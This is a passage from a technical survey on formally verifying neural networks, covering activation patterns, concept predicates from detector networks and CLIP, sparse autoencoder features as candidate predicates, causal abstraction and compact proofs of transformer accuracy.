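|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
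| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons in the pattern, so fewer images follow it. For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels as a 1 every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, while neighbourhoods of the training images cover none.

The guarantee is less useful than the coverage suggests. We have to run the network on an image to find out whether it follows the pattern, and doing so already gives us the network's label. The proof also doesn't show that the image really is a 1.

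The pattern is more useful for detecting attacks. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples, which are slightly altered copies that the network mislabels. They proved that no mislabelled image within a radius of 0.05 follows the correct digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, and for six of the seven this held even at 0.3. The network is still not robust at these images in the usual sense, but a system that rejected every image that didn't follow the pattern would be safe from such attacks. It would also reject about one in six genuine 1s.

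The results were weaker on a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs, where the researchers tested seven images against one wrong label each. With δ = 0.9, the proof succeeded for six images at a radius of 0.012 and for three at 0.12.

### Searching for minimal patterns

Removing a neuron from a pattern lets more inputs follow it, so a proof for a shorter pattern covers more inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no neuron can be removed without breaking the proof. Their simplest method removes one neuron at a time, runs Marabou, and puts the neuron back if the proof fails. A faster method removes random groups of neurons.

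A third method uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter. Suppose the pattern requires neurons 1, 2 and 4 to be active, and an adversarial example activates only neuron 1. At least one of neurons 2 and 4 must stay in the pattern, because otherwise the adversarial example would match it. The method keeps both, repeats this for many adversarial examples, and calls the verifier only at the end.

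The table gives the results for the digit 0 on an MNIST network of the same shape as before.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Removing random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Using adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

A proved pattern can only cover inputs that the network labels as 0. If it covered all of them, it would just restate the network's decision, so high coverage is not a goal in itself. A pattern of 480 neurons is far too long for a person to read, and Geng and colleagues leave interpreting the neurons to future work.

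They also applied the third method to the last layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier. These layers contain 8,192 neurons. The patterns rejected every adversarial example in the test, but the network was too large for a proof.

### Concepts defined by a second network

Many properties that people care about involve concepts nobody can define in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. They train a second network, called a specification network, to detect stop signs. If f is the network that controls the car and g is the detector, the property becomes

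if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier combines the equations of both networks, gives them the same input x, and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" but f does not slow the car. Xie and colleagues needed only small changes to Marabou to do this. The concept is a predicate on the image, not on the activation vectors of f.

They ran 2,200 queries on small networks for MNIST digits and German traffic signs. One property, modelled on the stop-sign example, required a classifier to agree with a detector for one class. Marabou proved this property for all the traffic-sign classifiers, which had 36 hidden neurons and took 16 × 16 pixel images. The remaining queries all ended in counterexamples, except for one that timed out.

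Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution explains the successful proofs. Another possible explanation is that some detectors never output "yes", which would make the property true but meaningless. The researchers report no accuracy figures that would rule this out.

A specification network can also make counterexamples more useful. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input but does so poorly for unfamiliar images. When they restricted a query to images the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked like digits, whereas those from the unrestricted query looked like random noise.

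The method adds a second network to every query, which makes large networks even harder to handle. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that such solver-based methods cannot scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks.

### Concepts from vision-language models

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) turns concepts into predicates on activation vectors. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors and gives matching pairs similar directions. The network under test, ResNet18, classifies images into ten classes such as truck and car. It turns an image into an activation vector w of 512 numbers, and a single linear layer computes the class scores from w.

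A concept becomes a formula in three steps:

1. CLIP converts several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", into vectors. Their average, q, represents the concept "metallic".
2. The researchers fit a linear map plus a constant, Mw + d, that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from ResNet18's activation vector.
3. The strength of a concept in w is the cosine of the angle between Mw + d and q.

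The predicate "wheels > ears" says that "wheels" is stronger than "ears". Both cosines contain the length of Mw + d, which cancels, so the predicate is equivalent to

(Mw + d) · (q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖ − q_ears/‖q_ears‖) > 0.

This is a single linear inequality over the 512 values in w. A typical property is that wheels > ears whenever the network predicts "truck". Proving this would suggest that the network chose the label for a sensible reason.

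Each query took at most a few seconds because the solver handled only the final linear layer and the concept formulas, not the rest of ResNet18. Instead of analysing the earlier layers, Mangal and colleagues put a box around the activation vectors of sample images and checked the property for every vector in the box. The box may contain vectors that no image produces, and it may miss those of new images. Their statement that proofs are possible "even for very large models" should therefore be read as applying to the vectors in the box, not to every image.

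The properties held only in small regions. The solver found large violations in a box around all images that ResNet18 labelled as trucks. Using only correctly labelled images reduced the violations. Grouping images by activation patterns, mined with the 2019 method of Gopinath and colleagues, reduced them further. Two of the 11 truck boxes had no violations, but each contained only one activation vector.

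A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), evaluates concept predicates on test images to locate faults and detect likely errors at runtime, which requires no proof over a region.

### Whether the second model gets the concept right

The main objection to both approaches is that a proof depends on the accuracy of the model that defines the concept. If a stop-sign detector misses signs covered in snow, the proof does not cover how the car reacts to them.

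Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data than the network under test, and preferably giving it a different architecture, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that researchers share specification networks publicly and that regulators supply reference versions. These measures could make a detector more trustworthy but would not show which signs it misses.

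Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map. They argue that vision-language models have learned many concepts and should improve with more data, and that a verifier can avoid concepts the model represents poorly. They also tested the map on images. For trucks, predicates such as wheels > ears held on most test images, but predicates involving the concept "text" did not.

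This test is good evidence for typical images, but the proof covers every vector in a box. Sample error and regional error in merged networks differ in the same way. The map also explains only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. In one case, CLIP correctly classified a plane that ResNet18 labelled as a ship. When CLIP's classifier was given ResNet18's mapped vector, it also output "ship".

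That error may be acceptable if the aim is to learn what ResNet18 represents, because the map then reproduces the network's mistake. It matters more if we read "wheels > ears" as a fact about the image. A separate detector like Xie and colleagues' is better for that, because it doesn't depend on the activations of the network under test.

### Refinement after a counterexample

A CEGAR loop refines the abstraction but keeps the property fixed. Most of the work on patterns and concepts changes the property instead. For example, if an input follows a pattern for the digit 1 but the network labels it as a 7, the counterexample is real. Making the pattern stricter excludes that input, but the resulting theorem is weaker because it covers fewer inputs.

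This also applies to Geng and colleagues' method of choosing neurons with adversarial examples. Like CEGAR, it picks predicates that separate the counterexample from the inputs to be covered, but the adversarial examples are real errors of the network. Mangal and colleagues chose their smaller boxes in advance, without using counterexamples, and Xie and colleagues report counterexamples but don't refine anything.

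The closest match to CEGAR is the use of patterns as intermediate steps in ACAS Xu proofs. The property is fixed in these proofs, and an input that follows the pattern but gives a bad output is spurious if it lies outside the set A. When Gopinath and colleagues find a spurious input, they add to the pattern all neurons in the layer that have the same state on every recorded input that follows the pattern. If that fails, they fix the whole layer to its states on one of those recorded inputs.

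Neither step uses the counterexample itself, so counterexamples trigger the refinement but don't guide it. Gopinath and colleagues also describe a guided version, which would add the counterexample to the data and retrain the decision tree, but they warn that it may need too many calls to the verifier.

Marabou 2.0 has a CEGAR mode. As Wu and colleagues describe it, this mode refines linear approximations of sigmoid and tanh and does not search for new patterns or concepts.

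## Could interpretable features supply the missing predicates?

Activation patterns are exact, but they can involve hundreds of neurons, and the concept predicates in the previous section rely on a second model to define each concept. Interpretability researchers hope to find concepts in the network's own activations. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that each represent one concept. If a few features explained why a property holds, they could serve as predicates for the network, as `new = old` did for the lock program.

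### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of one layer of a larger network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where h is the activation vector and σ an activation function. The encoder turns h into a list z of feature activations, none of them negative. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its activation. These directions form the *dictionary*. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², and either a penalty or the choice of σ keeps most entries of z at zero. The dictionary usually has far more directions than h has entries, but few features are active at once. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment,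 the limit was 64 out of 16,384. The *reconstruction error*, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation vector that the features leave out.

If σ is ReLU, each feature gives a candidate predicate

ReLU(w·h + b) > t,

where w and b are that feature's encoder weights and bias. For any t of at least 0, this is the same as the linear inequality w·h + b > t. A verifier can add it to a query as one extra neuron, ReLU(w·h + b − t), which is positive exactly when the predicate is true.

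Many recent SAEs use TopK instead, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to 0. Whether a feature is active then depends on all the other features, so an exact predicate would involve thousands of comparisons.

### What an abstraction needs from its predicates

Any linear inequality on h is an exact predicate, so exactness alone does not recommend features. They would have to make proofs shorter, which is most likely if:

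- a few features are enough to decide the property,
- the reconstruction error is small for every permitted input, not just on average,
- the features active in one layer largely determine those in the next,
- training a second SAE gives much the same dictionary, and
- a spurious counterexample points to a feature that would exclude it.

If the tool replaces h with its reconstruction ĥ, soundness depends only on the reconstruction error. A tool that instead keeps the whole network and uses features to divide a query into cases is sound with any features, even random directions, although bad features make it slow.

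### A proof with one feature

The earlier example network has a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(1 − x) and y = 2a + b, for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each neuron separately gives y ≤ 3, and the proof of y ≤ 2 used the equation a + b = 1.

An SAE can describe this layer with one feature, z = ReLU((a − b + 1)/2), which always equals x. The SAE reconstructs a as z and b as 1 − z, with no error on any permitted input.

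The bound z ≤ 1 doesn't help on its own, because it still allows a = b = 1, where z = ½ and y = 3. The exact reconstruction completes the proof, since a = z and b = 1 − z give y = 1 + z ≤ 2. The equation a + b = 1 describes a direction in which the activations never vary, whereas SAE training looks for directions in which they do. Much of what a proof needs may therefore lie in a bound on the reconstruction error rather than in the features.

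Now add a third neuron, c = ReLU(x − 0.9), and let y = 2a + b + 5c. Suppose the SAE keeps its one feature and reconstructs c as 0. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, c averages 0.005, and the mean squared error is only 0.05% of the activation vector's mean squared length. The reconstruction still gives y ≤ 2, but the true output reaches 2.5 at x = 1. A tool that ignored the error because it is small on average would report the false property y ≤ 2.1 as proved.

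A sound tool would bound c over the whole range. Since c is at most 0.1, y is at most 2 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5, and this bound is exact. In a large layer, such bounds can become very loose. Suppose a neuron in the next layer sums 1,000 activations with weights of 1 or −1, and the SAE's estimate of each activation can be off by 0.01. If the errors were random and independent, their sum would typically be about 0.3 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total error of 10 unless it can show that the errors cancel.

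### How much the features leave out

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider this measure too generous, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good.

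Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps only up to a point. A curve fits Gao and colleagues' results much better if it assumes that some error remains however large the SAE. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the remaining error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of h could predict about half of the error vector. In the middle layers, the part it could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew with the number of active features held fixed.

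Linear error is less of a problem for a verifier, which can represent a linear function exactly. But this function takes all of h as input, so the verifier could no longer reduce the layer to a few features. The nonlinear error would need a bound.

These measurements are averages over samples of text. Apparently nobody has published a bound on the largest error of a language model's SAE over a whole set of inputs. Computing one means running a verifier on the network and the SAE together. The GPT-4 dictionary alone has over 50 times as many features as the largest network in the reduction experiments had neurons, although most would probably stay inactive throughout a small region of inputs.

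### Features with gaps

As a dictionary grows, a general feature can split into more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes one SAE in which a feature for words starting with L had split into one for lowercase l and one for capital L. This would make a proof only slightly harder, because "either feature is active" is still a short predicate.

Chanin and colleagues also found a more awkward problem, which they call *absorption*. One feature in a Gemma 2 SAE seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Training for sparsity favors this arrangement because the SAE can reconstruct "short" with one active feature instead of two. They proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple setting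 where one feature is active only when a more general one is. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

Absorption could make refinement very slow, though it would not make a proof unsound. If a proof needed the fact that a word starts with S, the refinement loop might add an exception for "short", then another for the next absorbed word, and so on, much like the endless refinement of the program that needed x = y.

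Some evidence suggests that very large dictionaries recover the general features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. For categories such as places and species, some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. Other work, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), tries to build the hierarchy into the SAE.

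### Choosing features for a property

A proof would need the few features that matter for its property. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to whether a film review is positive. With thousands of candidates, some will correlate with the label by chance. To limit such false discoveries, Enkhbayar gave each feature an artificial partner that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label, and kept a feature only if a classifier gave it clearly more weight than its partner.

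The method kept 129 of the 512 most active features of a small language model, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The guarantee assumes that feature activations follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for numbers that are never negative and often zero. Enkhbayar also treats the other 75% as noise, but a feature can fail this test simply because its effect is weak. Even with the 129 selected features, the classifier was right on only 77.4% of its own training examples. The features are therefore far from being a small set of predicates that determine the label, although the labels came from people, not the language model.

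SAE features have also done poorly against linear probes, a simpler method in which researchers train a linear classifier on labelled activation vectors. None of the Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a probe at identifying first letters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs were worse than probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried several other uses of SAEs, such as finding spurious correlations, and got similar results without them.

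A probe has the same form as the candidate predicate, w·h + b > t, and adds no more to a query than that predicate does. So these results favour a different way of choosing w, and do not count against linear predicates in general. But to train a probe, someone has to think of the concept first and label examples of it. An SAE supplies candidates without labels, so it would suit an automatic refinement loop better.

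### Dictionaries that change between runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random initialisation. Many features in one SAE had no close match in the other, and some of these were easy to interpret. Features also vary with the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). SAEs trained on relatively little text gave almost equally good reconstructions, but most of their features were still different.

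| Study | Model and dictionary size | Compared with | Share of features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | another random start | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,000 | another random start | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | 95 other random starts | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, SAE trained on 50 million tokens | the same SAE type trained on 500 million | 29% |
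| Peng and colleagues | two text-embedding models, 4,000 | all five larger dictionaries | about 70% |

Paulo and Belrose counted two features as a match only if both their encoder and decoder weights were similar, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. The predicate depends on the encoder, and absorption can stop a feature from activating when it should, even if its direction is right. The 75% may therefore overstate how often the same predicate reappears.

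Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features matter little on average. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features of different runs lay in similar subspaces, so each run may describe the same region of activation space in different coordinates. A verifier could perhaps bound the activations within such a subspace without choosing particular features.

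Peng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a stable vocabulary. They prove that if some sparse dictionary describes every activation vector exactly, and its features occur in enough different combinations, then any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. But current SAEs are not exact, and good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

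A proof that uses an unstable dictionary is still valid, even if another training run would have found different directions. Instability is a bigger problem when the property being proved mentions a feature, such as "the deception feature is never active", because another run might then give a different property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that rare and context-specific features vary the most. A safety property could easily depend on one of those.

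### From one layer to the next

Predicate abstraction also requires working out which abstract states can follow which. SAE features make this hard, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024. Each feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a tool has to account for all of those neurons to determine how one feature affects another across a layer.

Researchers can replace a layer with a *transcoder*, a wider layer with few active features. They train it to give the same output as the original layer from the same input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers used a version that spans several layers to build a replacement for parts of an 18-layer language model. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the replacement's features influence one another and the output.

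Attribution graphs are closer to an abstract transition system than a list of features is, but each graph describes a single prompt. They also represent reconstruction error separately from the features. The PyPI page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, which describes a program that draws these graphs, lists "error nodes" alongside features and input tokens. A proof about many prompts would have to bound the values of those nodes.

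A transcoder can also reproduce a model's behaviour by a different method. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model with a known mechanism, where a transcoder spanning several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. This is acceptable in a proof if the output error is bounded. But that bound is probably harder to find when the two computations differ internally, because the verifier cannot compare them layer by layer.

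### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have their own definition of a valid simplification, called causal abstraction. It compares the effect of a change inside the network with the effect of the corresponding change to a simple model.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that one layer stores the sum of the first two. We test this by running the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replacing that layer's activations with those from the input 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

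This is a stronger test than correlation because it shows that the network uses the stored value. But researchers run it only on samples, and it requires the simple model to agree with the network, which an over-approximation does not have to do. The abstract traffic light that could stay on "go" forever was sound even though it often disagreed with the real light. A simple model that passes 99% of swaps could still miss the one input that violates a property.

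Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that this accuracy doesn't directly measure whether the intermediate values match. They borrow from program analysis one function that maps activation vectors to human-readable symbols and another that maps the symbols back to vectors. They require each step of the simple program to predict the next symbols correctly on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, and they also require the steps to work in combination.

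The second requirement is necessary because errors can accumulate. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least one of 20 steps could be wrong on 20% of inputs, and at least one of 100 steps could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues tested their conditions on a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with five variables can be true. They estimated the error rates from test data, so an interpretation that meets the conditions could still be wrong on a particular input.

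### Proofs shortened by understanding

The best evidence that interpretability can help with proofs comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 151 transformers, from different random starts, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer and no ReLU neurons. The researchers studied one of them and found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The others work the same way.

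They then used 102 proof strategies to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The table shows averages for some of these strategies.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's parts separately ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention works ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
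| Same, without a trick for bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that, in this architecture, a model that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, is also right on the full sequence. Using this fact made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the full explanation made the proof only another 16 times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. At this vocabulary size, most of the reduction in proof length therefore came from a fairly shallow understanding of the model. The sub-cubic proofs would have a larger advantage with a larger vocabulary, because the length of the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

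The bounds are loose because the explanation leaves out some small numbers that look like noise. The model's attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a very simple pattern approximates this product well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't accumulate. In models where the simple pattern fitted better, proofs of the same length gave better bounds.

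These proofs concern average accuracy, so they allow some wrong answers, while a verification query allows none. People also devised the strategies by hand, without SAEs. Later work extended the approach to ReLU layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how such a layer helps a small network perform modular addition, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source by how tight a bound each one gives and how much computation it takes. Researchers could grade explanations built from SAE features this way.

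### Circuits with a guarantee over a region

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe produces some behaviour. They usually test it by fixing the other components at constant values and comparing the output with the full network's on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a region. To check this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and bound the difference between their outputs with α,β-CROWN, much as Xiang and Shao compared two networks.

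Their basic algorithm removes one component at a time, much as Geng and colleagues shortened activation patterns, and puts it back if the proof fails. The table compares this with a version that uses samples instead of proofs. TaxiNet contains images taken from a taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Components: sampled / proved | Seconds: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
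| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

Every proved circuit holds over its region because the algorithm removes a component only when it can prove that the circuit will still hold there. The size of these circuits is more informative. They need only a few more components than the sampled ones, so a small part of a network can be enough to reproduce its output throughout a small region.

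The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others, and the method does not require them to have a meaning. It also does not save time on a first proof, since the verifier has to analyse the whole network many times to find the circuit. A finished circuit might speed up later queries on the same region, with δ as a safety margin, but Hadad and colleagues did not test this.

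### A refinement loop with features

No published work appears to use SAE features as the predicates in a CEGAR loop. The recent proposal in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* is meant to work with many kinds of abstraction, but its refinement step makes a merged network larger. A loop with features is therefore conjecture. It might work like this:

1. Choose a layer and train an SAE on it. Using only the layers up to that point, prove bounds on the features and on the reconstruction error for all permitted inputs.
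2. Replace those earlier layers with a few of the bounds, and check the property on the rest of the network.
3. If the verifier finds an activation vector that violates the property, look for a proved bound that this vector breaks. Such a vector is spurious, so add the bound and return to step 2.
4. If it breaks none of them, search for an input that produces it. If that fails, look for a new direction or split on neurons.

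In the example with y = 2a + b, the loop could start with a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1. The verifier would return a = b = 1, where the reconstruction is wrong by ½ for each neuron. The reconstruction error is always 0 on permitted inputs, so adding that bound on the error excludes a = b = 1 and completes the proof.

Ideally, a dictionary of features would give the refinement loop a list of candidate predicates, as the program text did for SLAM. Each candidate is a linear inequality that a verifier can handle, and a poor choice wastes time without making the proof unsound. The features might capture relations among hundreds of neurons that would take many splits on activation signs to express. A proof that needed only a few features people understand would also explain why the property holds.

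Sceptics can reply that SAE training rewards reconstructing typical activations, while refinement needs directions that exclude impossible activations. A tool could compute such directions from the failed proof, as interpolation does for programs, and nothing in that computation would favour readable ones. Proving the bounds in step 1 might also take longer than answering the original query, particularly for the reconstruction error. Branch and bound also already has predicates that require no training.

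Researchers could test this on a small image classifier. They would give the same verifier an equal number of splits on SAE features, probe directions, random directions and single neurons, and count how many cases each proof takes. If features did no better than random directions, their meaning would not help the proof.
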